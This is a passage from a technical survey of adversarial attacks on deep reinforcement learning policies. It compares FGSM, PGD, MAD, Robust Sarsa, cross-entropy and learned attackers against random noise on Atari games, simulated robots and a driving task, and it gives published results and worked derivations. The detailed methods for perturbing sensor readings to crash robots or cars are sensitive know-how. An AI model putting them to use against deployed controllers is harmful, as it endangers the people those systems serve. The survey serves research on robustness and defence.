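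Those are also the steps where changing the action matters least. In a DQN policy the scores are Q-values, so the gap is the network's estimate of how much return the policy loses by taking the second-best action. If the estimates are right, the average loss per step in this example is about 6,700 times as large under FGSM as under noise. Real gaps are not distributed so neatly, but the conclusion is much the same as long as near-ties are no more common than wider gaps.

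In Pong, some changes of action make no difference, because the six actions have only three effects: up, down and stay. When the ball is far away, even a wrong move usually leaves time to recover, which is consistent with the weakness of the blind attack on every tenth frame. The few action changes that noise causes are scattered across the episode, not concentrated in the moments that decide a point.

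Policies with continuous actions lack this protection, so noise disturbs a robot at every step. Whether the noise does harm depends on how the errors build up.

### Independent errors average out over time

Imagine a controller that holds a joint at a target angle. Let e be the joint's error, and suppose that the controller corrects a tenth of the error it observes at each step. If the sensor reading is off by δ, the controller observes e + δ, and the next error is

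e′ = e − 0.1(e + δ) = 0.9e − 0.1δ.

An attacker who always adds δ = ε drives the error to a steady −ε, at which point the false reading looks perfect and the controller stops correcting. If δ is instead a fresh random number between −ε and ε at each step, the variance v of the error settles where

v = 0.81v + 0.01 × ε²/3,

which gives v = 0.0175ε² and a standard deviation of 0.13ε. The constant false reading does 7.5 times as much, although there is only one input and so nothing to cancel across inputs. Part of this is again the factor √3. The remaining factor of 4.4 comes from time, because each random error partly undoes earlier ones.

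The two effects multiply. If a controller of this kind reads 11 equally weighted inputs, the steady error under a constant worst-case perturbation is 25 times the standard deviation under noise.

Control engineers call the largest factor by which a system can amplify a sustained disturbance its worst-case gain, or H∞ norm. The H2 norm is the typical size of the output when the input is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. For the joint, the worst-case gain is 1 and the H2 norm is 0.23, so an attacker can aim for an output as large as the disturbance, while independent noise typically produces one only 0.23 times as large.

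Both numbers depend on how stable the loop is. If the controller overreacts and corrects 1.9 times the error it observes, then e′ = −0.9e − 1.9δ, and the joint swings past its target at every step and settles only slowly. The same noise is no longer harmless, because it produces errors with a standard deviation of 2.5ε, 19 times as large as before. A constant false reading still causes an error of only ε. The attacker does the most damage with a false reading that changes sign at every step, in time with the swing, which causes an error of 19ε.

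This may also help explain why a held FGSM perturbation worked so well in Pong, although the game is not a linear loop. Noise can also persist. If a sensor picks up a random offset when it starts and keeps it, the slow joint's error ends up with a standard deviation of 0.58ε instead of 0.13ε.

### Small errors near the best action cost little

Even a disturbed action need not cost much. If a\* is the best action in a state and the return varies smoothly around it, the slope of the Q-value at a\* is zero. For a small error u,

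Q(s, a\* + u) ≈ Q(s, a\*) − ½cu²,

where c measures how sharply the value falls on either side. An error a tenth as large therefore costs a hundredth as much. The same arithmetic applies to the angle error of the slow joint, if straying from the target carries a cost that grows with the square. A steady error of ε then costs 57 times as much as the noise does.

No trained policy is exactly optimal, so in practice the loss also includes a term bu, which is proportional to the error. Under random noise this term averages out to about zero, because u is positive about as often as it is negative. An attacker can choose the sign of u at every step so that the term always adds to the loss. The extra loss from an attack therefore grows roughly in proportion to the error, while the average extra loss from noise still grows with the square of the error.

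The approximation fails near a limit, such as the tilt at which the hopper's episode ends. If a policy gains speed by running close to that limit, a small error can lower its score by hundreds of points. Noise then lowers the score through occasional falls rather than a slight loss at every step.

### Noise on Atari games

On Atari games, all the conditions favour the policy: thousands of inputs, discrete actions and, in many games, long stretches when the next move matters little. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) tested 13 policies over 1,000 episodes each in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*. The last column of the table gives the result of the best-action attack at the same ℓ∞ budget.

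| Game | Victim | ε | No attack | Random noise | Best-action attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 |
| Pong | DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 |
| Freeway | DQN | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 |
| Seaquest | DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 |
| Alien | DQN | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 |
| Tutankham | DQN | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 |
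| Breakout | A2C | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 86 |
| Seaquest | A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 356 |
| Pong | A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −4 |
| Alien | A2C | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 1,062 |
| Tutankham | A2C | 0.001 | 258 | 260 | 139 |
| RoadRunner | A2C | 0.002 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 9,198 |

Under noise, 12 of the 13 policies scored within 5 per cent of their normal result, and some scored slightly higher. The exception was the DQN policy on Seaquest, which lost 23 per cent. Scores varied widely between episodes, but a difference of nearly 2,500 points across 1,000 episodes is far too large to be chance. The network may often give different actions nearly equal values, which would explain the drop. The A2C policy on the same game lost no points at ten times the budget, so the cause lies in the DQN network rather than in Seaquest.

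All but one of these budgets are smaller than a single grey level, and such faint noise would probably do little. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Wang, 2022) used a budget of four grey levels and averaged results over 2,500 episodes across five PPO policies per game. Its gradient attacks used seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM-like steps and brings the result back within the budget after each one.

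| Game | No attack | Random noise | Range under three gradient attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 99.44 | 98.70 | −8.91 to 11.15 |
| Space Invaders | 2,836 | 2,846 | 63 to 133 |
| Carnival | 4,387 | 4,389 | 524 to 766 |

Four grey levels are about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under the 0.02 that the Pong policy tolerated in 2017. Wang thus confirms, with many more episodes, that visible random noise of this size has almost no effect on an Atari policy. Gradient attacks of the same size reduced the PPO policies' scores by at least 80 per cent.

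### Noise on simulated robots

Robots are not immune in this way. The noise figures below come from the 2021 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who ran 50 episodes per setting against PPO policies. Sun and colleagues give identical figures, so the two papers provide only one set of measurements. The gradient attack in the table is maximal action difference (MAD), which moves the policy's output as far as possible from its normal value.

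| Robot | Inputs | ε | No attack | Random noise | Loss from noise | MAD | Loss from MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 34% | 1,410 | 55% |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 33% | 2,869 | 36% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 23% | 1,836 | 74% |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 7% | 1,759 | 69% |

The number of inputs seems to matter. The Ant has by far the most inputs and lost the least to noise. Budgets differ between robots, but the Ant and the HalfCheetah had the same budget, and the HalfCheetah lost three times as large a share of its score to noise. Under MAD the two lost similar shares. The gradient attack lowered the Ant's score by about nine times as much as noise did, compared with 1.6 times for the Hopper.

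The number of inputs cannot be the whole explanation. Walker2d and the HalfCheetah both have 17 inputs, yet Walker2d lost more to noise even though its noise budget was a third as large. The two robots also differ in their bodies, in how stable their policies are and in how they fail. The Ant's four legs may protect it as much as its 111 inputs do. Separating these causes would require tests on the same robot that change only the number of sensors.

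Noise raised the standard deviation of the HalfCheetah's score across episodes from 98 points without an attack to 1,378. A small loss at every step would have lowered all the scores by a similar amount. Such a wide spread suggests that the policy coped in some episodes and went badly wrong in others, which is consistent with the argument about edges. For Walker2d, the standard deviation rose from 635 to 1,200.

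On Walker2d, the average scores under noise and MAD differ by 138 points, which could easily be chance given how much the 50 episodes vary. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack that follows the gradient of a critic's value estimates instead of the policy's output. Under this attack, the policies scored 3,424 on Walker2d and 5,761 on HalfCheetah, more than under noise, although these differences could also be chance. A gradient helps an attacker only if it is the gradient of a quantity that matters for the return, and PPO's critic does not estimate Q-values.

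### When noise does harm

These results suggest when random errors matter on their own. A policy with only ten or twenty inputs gets little protection from errors cancelling out. Large enough noise hurts any policy, as it did at β = 0.05 in Pong, and a constant offset hurts sooner than fresh noise because it doesn't average out. A machine that overcorrects, or runs close to the point of falling, can turn modest noise into large errors. Legged robots often meet several of these conditions, and random pushes to their bodies raise similar problems.

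A driving policy has few inputs too. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) simulates a left turn across oncoming traffic. The policy receives the car's speed and heading and the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles, and it chooses an acceleration. A policy trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions, completed every turn when it was not attacked. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning to cause collisions cut its success rate to 6.5 per cent at ε = 0.05.

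Random noise with a radius of 0.05 shifted the chosen acceleration only moderately. One policy hardened against attacks stayed within 0.15 of its normal output, and another deviated by more than 0.2 a few times. Fan and colleagues thought such shifts might make the ride unpleasant but would not necessarily have severe consequences.

The comparison between the noise and the attacker is imperfect. The noise had a fixed ℓ2 length of 0.05, whereas the attacker had an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, which allows longer perturbations. The researchers also judged the noise by shifts in acceleration and the attacker by collisions.

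In a second test, Fan and colleagues compared changes of equal size in different directions. They moved each of five observations by up to 0.1, either along the gradient of the policy's output or at right angles to it. Moves along the gradient changed the acceleration more, as the linear argument predicts. Of the policies without their own defence, one trained with TD3, a successor to DDPG, reacted least. But reacting little at single moments did not protect it from the trained attacker, which coordinated errors over the whole turn. Under that attacker at ε = 0.05, the policy completed only 5 per cent of its turns, against 74 per cent with no interference.

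## Gradient attacks that aim at the return, from 2017

The best-action attack ignores reward, so the action it provokes may be almost as good as the original. Unlike a classifier's answer, which is either right or wrong, a wrong move in a game can be harmless or lose the match. Lin, Hong and colleagues argued in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) that an attacker should look for the action that takes away the most reward. Later gradient attacks try to do this by changing the objective, the timing or how far ahead they look.

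### Pushing towards the worst action

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the lowest-value attack. Let w be the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. The attacker looks for a false reading x that minimises

J = −log π(w | x),

which makes the worst action as likely as possible. Lowering the probability of the best action, by contrast, does not guarantee that the worst one gains.

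An attacker often needs a larger budget to make the victim choose the worst action than the runner-up. In the earlier example with four inputs, the first action led the second by 0.08, and any budget above 0.073 closed the gap. Suppose that these scores are Q-values, that the worst action scores 0.5 less than the first, and that the weights in that gap add up to 2 in absolute size. The attacker then needs a budget above 0.25 to raise the worst action above the first. If the attack succeeds, the victim loses 0.5, about six times as much as from a switch to the runner-up. At ε = 0.1 the worst-action attack may change nothing, while the best-action attack still makes the victim lose 0.08.

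Pattanaik and colleagues therefore checked each perturbation before using it. They computed the gradient of J, scaled it to length 1 and tried several random step lengths along it. For each resulting perturbation, they found the action the victim would take and that action's Q-value in the true state, then kept the perturbation that gave the lowest Q-value. A cruder version applied the same check to samples of random noise.

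They tested both versions on double DQN, a variant of DQN that corrects inflated Q-values, in two small tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. The checked gradient search did the most damage, and checked noise came second. Both beat the best-action attack and an attack that followed the gradient for the same number of steps without a check. Much of their strength therefore seems to come from checking the Q-values. The tasks have only four and two inputs, so a modest number of random samples covers the possibilities well, which would not be true of an Atari screen.

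### Choosing the moment and the destination

Lin and colleagues asked when to attack. An episode of L steps offers 2^L choices of which steps to perturb, far too many to search, so they used a rule of thumb. They computed

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s),

the difference in probability between the policy's most and least preferred actions, and attacked only when c exceeded a threshold. For DQN they first turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. The value-guided timing of Kos and Song rests on a similar idea.

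At the chosen moments, the attack used a slower optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner to find a small perturbation that makes the policy take its least preferred action. The ℓ∞ limit was 0.007, nearly two grey levels. Across five Atari games, attacking 25 per cent of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking every step. In one Pong episode, a perturbation at step 84, when the ball was close, changed the policy's move from up to down, and it missed the ball. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, did not affect the score.

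The rule measures how strongly the policy favors an action, which is only a proxy for how much the choice of action affects the return. An A3C policy may give one action a high probability even where every action works equally well, and c would still be high.

The same researchers also built a steering attack, which they call the enchanting attack, to bring the victim to a state of the attacker's choice. It works in a loop:

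1. A video-prediction network, trained without access to the victim, forecasts the screen that a given sequence of actions would produce.
2. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens lie closest to the target, and samples new sequences resembling those. It repeats this several times.
3. The attacker perturbs the current screen so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence.
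4. The game moves on one step and the attacker plans again from the new screen.

In three of the five games, the attack reached the target more than 70 per cent of the time when the target was less than 40 steps away. It did worse on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the forecasts less accurate. Lin and colleagues created the targets by playing random actions from the same starting point, so every target was reachable. They don't report how often an undisturbed policy would have ended up equally close, so the success rate is hard to interpret for short distances.

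Pattanaik and colleagues objected that the video model is unnecessary because a trained value function already contains information about the worst sequence of actions. This objection is fair if the attacker only wants to lower the score, but a value function does not help an attacker who wants the victim in a particular place for reasons unrelated to the victim's reward.

### Finding a usable critic for robots

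For a DDPG policy π(s), Pattanaik and colleagues followed the gradient of Q(x, π(x)) with respect to the false reading x. Part of this gradient comes from the change in the action. The rest comes from how the value would change if the reading were true, which misleads the attacker. For example, a hopper's Q-value is lower when its torso actually sinks, so the gradient can lead the attacker to report a low torso even though the false reading does not move it.

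Zhang and colleagues corrected this in 2020 by keeping the true state s in the critic, so that only the action depends on the false reading. The attacker then minimises

Q(s, π(x)) over all x within the budget.

They found the corrected version more successful, but it still depends on the quality of the critic. With PPO the attacker has only V, and minimising V(x) finds a reading that looks like a bad situation but may not lead to a bad action.

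Their solution, Robust Sarsa, is to train a separate critic for the attack. The attacker runs the fixed policy, records its states, actions and rewards, and fits Q by minimising

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²,

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, λ sets the weight of the second sum, and the maximum runs over actions â close to a. The first sum is the error that the standard algorithm Sarsa reduces: each Q-value should equal the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next step. The second penalises a critic whose estimates jump when the action barely changes, since the slope of such a critic would send the attacker in a meaningless direction. The attacker then uses the new critic in the corrected lowest-value attack.

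### Moving the action as far as possible

MAD, from the same 2020 paper, needs no critic. For a policy that draws its actions from a bell curve with centre π(s) and covariance Σ, the attacker maximises

(π(x) − π(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (π(x) − π(s)).

Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to shifts in torques that the policy normally varies little. Zhang and colleagues justify MAD with their upper bound on the loss of value, which is small whenever the action probabilities barely change. A large change in action therefore allows a large loss but does not guarantee it.

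They compared the attacks on one PPO policy per robot, over 50 episodes each, with the ℓ∞ budgets listed earlier. The "V attack" column gives the result of minimising PPO's own value estimate.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | V attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

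Walker2d gives the clearest evidence that an attack's objective matters. MAD changed the robot's torques as much as it could, but the robot kept walking, while Robust Sarsa cut the score by 80 per cent with the same budget. On the Humanoid, the two attacks did almost equal damage. Under an attack that combined both objectives, the three robots scored 734, 927 and 884, close to their scores under Robust Sarsa alone.

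These results depend on the policy as well as the robot. In the 2021 comparison, MAD lowered the score of a different Walker2d policy from 4,472 to 2,869. The hopper's scores under noise also differ, at 2,915 here and 2,101 in 2021, although the two policies scored almost the same when undisturbed. A gap that large over 50 episodes is unlikely to be chance, so the noise or some other part of the set-up probably differed.

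### Why FGSM can stall on continuous actions

A single FGSM step cannot maximise the MAD objective if it starts from the true reading. For example, suppose a policy has one input and one output, with π(s) = 2s. If the attacker adds δ to the input, the squared change in the action is 4δ², which has slope 8δ. At δ = 0 the slope and its sign are both zero, so FGSM does not change the input. The same happens with any smooth network, because the distance between the new and old actions is at its minimum, zero, before the attack begins. With discrete actions, the best-action attack avoids this problem because the probability of the preferred action has a non-zero slope from the start.

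A small random change to the input restores the gradient. For a linear policy with a single output, almost any starting point is enough, and FGSM then finds the largest possible shift in one step. But the starting point also determines whether the torque goes up or down, and one direction may be much more harmful. Zhang and colleagues solved the zero-gradient problem for MAD with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every gradient step.

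The attacker can also measure the distance from a different target action. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* contains an example called FGM_C. It draws a target a at random within 0.00005 of each component of the policy's normal action and computes

x = s − η ∇‖π(s) − a‖² / length of that gradient,

where η is the ℓ2 budget. The target is extremely close, but dividing the gradient by its own length turns even a tiny gradient into a full-sized perturbation. The result is a random push that acts only along input directions to which the policy responds.

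FGM_QAC, in the same paper, replaces the distance with a critic. It follows the gradient of Q(s, π(x)), scaled to length η, with the critic's state held fixed as in the 2020 correction. This does not completely remove the problem, because training moves the policy towards the action that maximises Q, where the slope of Q with respect to the action is zero. A trained policy's action is usually slightly off that maximum, so some gradient remains, but small training errors may determine its direction. Both variants attack a HalfCheetah policy trained with soft actor-critic.

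### Looking further than one step

The Q-values in the lowest-value attack and in Robust Sarsa estimate the return the victim would get if nobody attacked it later. Suppose that a robot can choose between a direct route worth 10 points, a path along a cliff worth 9 and a slow detour worth 8. The lowest-value attack sends it on the detour, so it loses 2 points. An attacker who plans two steps ahead would send it along the cliff, where one more false reading would make it go over the edge and lose all 10.

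An attacker with a model of the dynamics can plan in this way. If f predicts the next state from the present state and action, then

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ + δₜ)).

The attacker can apply f repeatedly to express the predicted reward over the next H steps as one function of the H perturbations. Backpropagating through f and the policy then gives the gradient with respect to all H perturbations at once, accounting for the effect of early perturbations on later states. Weng and colleagues introduced this kind of attack for continuous control in 2020, using a learned model in place of f. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) credits them with a framework that covers attacks on both observations and actions.

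The attack fails where the model f is inaccurate, and errors in f build up over the H steps. Lin and colleagues had trouble with random enemies for the same reason, although they searched over actions by sampling instead of following a gradient.

### One step or many

FGSM trusts the signs it computes at the starting point for the whole step. PGD recomputes them on the way:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj[xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ))],

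where L is the quantity to increase, α is the step size and Proj moves any input that has left the permitted range back to its edge. On a linear score, the signs never change and both methods end at the same point. Suppose instead that L rises until an input has moved by 0.04 and then falls. FGSM with ε = 0.1 jumps well past the peak, while PGD with steps of 0.02 stays close to it.

In the 2020 tests by Zhang and colleagues, ten PGD steps with a budget of one grey level cut a DQN policy's score from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. Tekgul and Marchal's FGSM attack reached the same minimum scores in Pong and Freeway, but with two and a half times the budget and against different networks.

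Zhang, Duan and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, controlled by PPO policies. The table gives the loss in average reward per step over 20 episodes.

| Attack | Aliengo, ε = 0.025 | ANYmal, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| FGSM, one step | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 22.0% | 29.4% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 25.5% | 29.5% |
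| FGSM with a random start, 20 steps | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| FGSM with momentum, 20 steps | 16.2% | 23.0% |

The ANYmal percentages here are calculated from the raw rewards in the paper. The paper's own percentages are higher because they divide the loss in reward by Aliengo's normal reward of 0.941 instead of ANYmal's 1.141.

Most of the gain comes within the first ten steps. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, helped less than plain repetition. It was designed to make perturbations transfer to unseen networks, which is no advantage to an attacker who has the victim's weights.

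### Reading Q-values out of the policy

An attacker may have the policy but no critic, and no simulator in which to train one. Wang proved in 2022 that under one condition the policy's own probabilities are enough. The condition is that they follow a softmax of the Q-values,

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/μ) / Z,

where μ is positive and both μ and Z depend only on the true state s. Taking logarithms gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a)/μ − log Z. If a false reading x changes the probabilities to π(a | x), then

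−Σ π(a | x) log π(a | s) = log Z − (1/μ) Σ π(a | x) Q(s, a).

The left side is the cross-entropy between the attacked and the normal policy. The attacker can compute it from the policy alone, and it is largest exactly when the expected Q-value is smallest.

Suppose that three actions have Q-values of 3, 2 and 0, that μ = 1, and that the budget allows two perturbations, A and B.

| | Normal | Under A | Under B |
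|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of action 1 (Q = 3) | 0.705 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Probability of action 2 (Q = 2) | 0.259 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability of action 3 (Q = 0) | 0.035 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Expected Q-value | 2.63 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.71 | 1.25 | 1.45 |

The best-action attack chooses A because it makes action 1 least likely. The cross-entropy attack chooses B, which costs the victim more.

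Wang states the theorem for optimal policies, but the proof assumes a policy that maximises the expected Q-value while keeping a minimum amount of randomness. Without that requirement, the best policy always takes the top action, and the values of the other actions can't be inferred from its probabilities. A trained network may meet the condition only roughly. If two actions are equally good and the policy has settled on one, it gives the other a tiny probability, and the attack treats that harmless action as disastrous.

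When a policy draws continuous actions from a Gaussian whose covariance does not depend on the state, the cross-entropy in the theorem equals half the MAD objective plus a constant, so the same perturbation maximizes both. The theorem's condition then requires the Q-value to fall off equally on both sides of the unattacked action, at a rate set by the covariance. MAD failed on Walker2d, where Robust Sarsa succeeded with the same budget, which suggests that the Walker2d policy was far from meeting this condition.

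The theorem also covers only one step. Its Q-values are again those of a victim that is not attacked after that step, so in the cliff example the cross-entropy attack would choose the detour. Wang calls the attack greedy and notes that finding the best sequence of perturbations is itself a reinforcement-learning problem.

### Three attacks that undefended policies cannot rank

The three gradient attacks in Wang's Atari experiment were the cross-entropy attack and PGD versions of the best-action and lowest-value attacks. The table shows each attack's scores against PPO policies that had not been trained to resist attacks.

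| Game | No attack | Best-action | Lowest-value | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 99.4 | 11.2 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Space Invaders | 2,836 | 133 | 68 | 63 |
| Carnival | 4,387 | 766 | 524 | 542 |

All three attacks disabled the policies. The best-action attack was the weakest in each game. The other two had effects too similar to rank, and once a policy has lost nearly all of its return, a stronger attack can't reduce it much further.

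The attacks differ more in effectiveness against policies trained to resist them. Wang tested three such policies per game, and the cross-entropy attack produced the lowest score in seven of the nine cases, sometimes by a small margin. The lowest-value attack was the least effective in seven, probably because the allowed perturbation can't make a hardened policy choose the worst action, as in the example with a gap of 0.5, so aiming only at that action achieves little.

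The experiment does not test the theorem's condition. Wang's lowest-value attack did not use Q-values either. It assumed that the policy's least probable action was the worst one. The sign in the published pseudocode is also worth checking before reimplementing the method, because the pseudocode as printed lowers the cross-entropy instead of raising it.

### Spending the budget unevenly, 2025 and 2026

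FGSM moves every input by the full ε, whether or not the input matters. The STAR attack of Zhang, Duan and colleagues takes the direction from a sign gradient and uses a second network to decide how far each input moves. It adds a little noise before computing the gradient so that the gradient does not vanish. The second network marks some inputs as critical, and these move by βε while the rest move by (1 − β)ε, with β between 0 and 1. The attacker trains this network by reinforcement learning to lower the victim's reward, so STAR is partly a trained attacker.

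STAR lowered the reward by 33.9 per cent on Aliengo and 37.4 per cent on ANYmal, more than any of the gradient attacks in the comparison. The next most effective attack, a version of FGSM that randomly transforms the input before each gradient, lowered it by 28.4 and 31.5 per cent. These measurements are the evidence for STAR, because the paper's theory does not support it. Both of its theorems about successful attacks rely on the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability under attack minus its normal probability. That sum is always zero because probabilities add up to 1. The "necessary" condition therefore holds for every attack, and the "sufficient" one is useless because it can hold only if the attack leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged.

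*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* varies the overall size of the perturbation from state to state. A gradient method such as FGM_QAC supplies the direction, and a critic that takes the size as an extra input predicts the return for 40 candidate sizes. The attacker uses these predictions to find the largest size that preserves a chosen share of the gap between the return without an attack and the return under a full-strength one. If those returns are 10,000 and 2,000 and the share is 0.6, the predicted return at that size must be at least 6,800. The attacker then draws the size it applies from a random distribution that stays within this limit 99 per cent of the time and favours much smaller values. The method weakens the attack in states where a full-strength one would ruin the episode, because its purpose is to train policies that can still learn while under attack.

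## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, 2019 to 2021

Most of the gradient attacks above choose a perturbation for its effect on the next action, or for the return the victim would get if the attack then stopped. An attacker who perturbs every step needs the sequence of perturbations that does the most damage overall. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) showed that finding this sequence is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Zhang and colleagues published much the same construction in 2020 and used it in 2021 to train the attacker that lowered the hopper's score to 636.

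### The victim as part of the environment

Because the victim's weights are fixed, a given reading always produces the same action, or the same probabilities over actions. An attacker can therefore treat the victim as one more component of the simulator, placed between the false reading and the next state. This gives the attacker a Markov decision process of its own:

- The state is the true state s, which the attacker can see.
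- The action is the false reading ŝ, which must lie within the budget.
- The probability of the next state s′ is Σ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a), summed over the victim's actions a.
- The reward is the victim's reward with its sign reversed.

The best policy in this process is the most damaging attack the budget allows. Under mild conditions, every Markov decision process has a best policy that always picks the same action in a given state, so the attacker gains nothing by randomising or remembering earlier steps.

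Russo and Proutiere enforce the budget by removing forbidden readings from the attacker's options, while Zhang and colleagues leave them in but attach a reward so negative that the best attacker never chooses them.

The attacker can also have other goals. Russo and Proutiere suggest rewarding it for steering the system into particular states, or for the energy the victim spends. The second reward could make the machine oscillate.

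Let Ṽ(s) be the victim's value in state s under the worst attack. It satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)],

where the minimum runs over all readings ŝ within the budget, the first sum over actions and the second over next states. This is the usual equation for the value of a policy, except that the attacker chooses the reading and Ṽ appears on both sides. Zhang and colleagues proved that anyone who knows the victim and the dynamics can solve it by repetition: start with any guess for Ṽ, compute the right-hand side for every state, and use the results as the next guess. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. At γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps reduce it to a hundredth.

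### An example with two states

Suppose a victim in state A has three actions. The first ends the episode with 10 points, and the second ends it with 2. The third earns nothing immediately but leads to state B, where the victim normally takes an action worth 8 points. A false reading in B can make it take another action, which loses 100 points. Rewards are not discounted, and the attacker can trigger any of these actions within its budget.

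The three actions in A have Q-values of 10, 2 and 8 if nobody attacks in B. The lowest-value attack therefore makes the victim take the second action, and the victim ends with 2 points. An attacker that plans ahead makes the victim take the third action, then perturbs the reading again in B, and the victim ends with −100.

The repeated calculation finds this plan in two sweeps.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
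|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 8 |
| After one sweep | min(10, 2, 8) = 2 | min(8, −100) = −100 |
| After two sweeps | min(10, 2, −100) = −100 | −100 |

In state A, the first sweep gives the same choice as the lowest-value attack. Whenever the sweeps start from the victim's normal values, the first one is a lowest-value attack that tries every permitted reading. Later sweeps add the effect of later perturbations. With exact Q-values, the lowest-value attack never leaves the victim better off than no attack, but it can do far less harm than the worst-case attack.

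The best perturbation in A depends on what the attacker can do in B. If no permitted reading in B triggers the bad action, B is worth 8 even under attack, and the planner also chooses to leave the victim with 2 points. The best perturbation also depends on how likely the victim is to reach B. Suppose the third action leads to B with probability q and otherwise ends the episode with 8 points. The victim's expected score from that action is then 8 − 108q, which is below 2 only if q exceeds about 5.6 per cent.

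### Defeating a policy that has no neural network

The construction works for any fixed policy, including one stored as a table. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 on a small grid. The victim earns 1 point for reaching a target, which ends the game, and loses 1 point whenever it enters a trap. The researchers computed the victim's best policy exactly, without a neural network, and the victim reached the target easily.

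They then let an attacker report any of the four neighbouring squares in place of the true one. The attacker repeatedly led the victim into a trap, so the victim's total reward fell without limit. The victim's table was correct for every square, but it could not allow for a falsely reported position. A policy with eight memory states, which the researchers computed to resist this attacker, earned nearly the full reward.

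Russo and Proutiere used a six-by-six grid to compare a planned attack with attacks that look one step ahead. The victim loses 1 point per move until it reaches the top-left or bottom-right corner, and the attacker may show it a false position one square away from its true one. The researchers implemented the best-action and lowest-value attacks by trying every permitted position, so neither could fail because of a poor gradient.

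According to the values in the paper, the victim never reached a corner from 27 of the 34 possible starting squares under the planned attack, 26 under the lowest-value attack and 10 under the best-action attack. Planning gained one square over an exhaustive lowest-value attack, under which the victim reached a corner from that square in five moves. On this grid, the choice of objective mattered far more than looking beyond the next step, unlike in the example with states A and B.

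### Training an attacker without the victim's weights

For a robot or a video game, the attacker cannot go through every state and usually does not know the transition probabilities, but it can learn from experience instead. Russo and Proutiere's black-box attacker needs to observe only the true states and the victim's rewards.

The main difficulty is the number of possible actions, since each one is an entire false reading. DQN would need a separate output for every reading, so Russo and Proutiere used DDPG. Their attacker network takes the true state and produces a vector x with one number per input. A fixed final layer applies

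x → min(1, ε/‖x‖) x,

which shortens x to length ε if it is longer, and then adds the result to the state. Because the budget appears only in this layer, they could train an attacker at ε = 0.05 and test it at other budgets without retraining.

DDPG improves the attacker by following the slope of a critic. If the attacker knows the victim's network, this slope has three factors:

∇J = −E[∇ₐQ(s, a) · ∇ŝπ(ŝ) · ∇φχ(s)].

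Here J is the attacker's return, φ denotes the attacker's weights, ŝ = χ(s) is the false reading the attacker produces for state s, and a = π(ŝ) is the victim's resulting action. The first factor is how the victim's Q-value changes with its action, the second is how that action changes with the false reading, and the third is how the reading changes with the attacker's weights.

The second factor is the victim's input gradient, which MAD and the lowest-value attack also follow on robots. In this white-box form, the trained attacker is a kind of gradient attack. Its critic estimates the victim's return under continued attack, unlike the critic in Robust Sarsa.

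A black-box attacker can't compute the second factor, so its critic takes the true state and the false reading and learns from experience how the reading affects the return. On the hopper, that critic has 22 inputs, 11 for the true state and 11 for the false reading. The white-box critic has 14, because it takes the three torques instead of the false reading.

The victim's gradient can also speed up the attacker's training. In one test, Russo and Proutiere sometimes mixed the attacker's random exploration with a step towards the victim's least likely action. They gave that step more weight when the victim strongly preferred one action, the same measure that Lin and colleagues used to time their attacks. On MountainCar, the task with the underpowered car, the victim's average score over 500 episodes was −103 without an attack, −135 under a gradient attack, −163 against an attacker trained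 with ordinary exploration, and −174 against one trained with gradient-guided exploration. Russo and Proutiere warn that the benefit of gradient guidance depends heavily on its settings.

### Results against a one-step gradient attack

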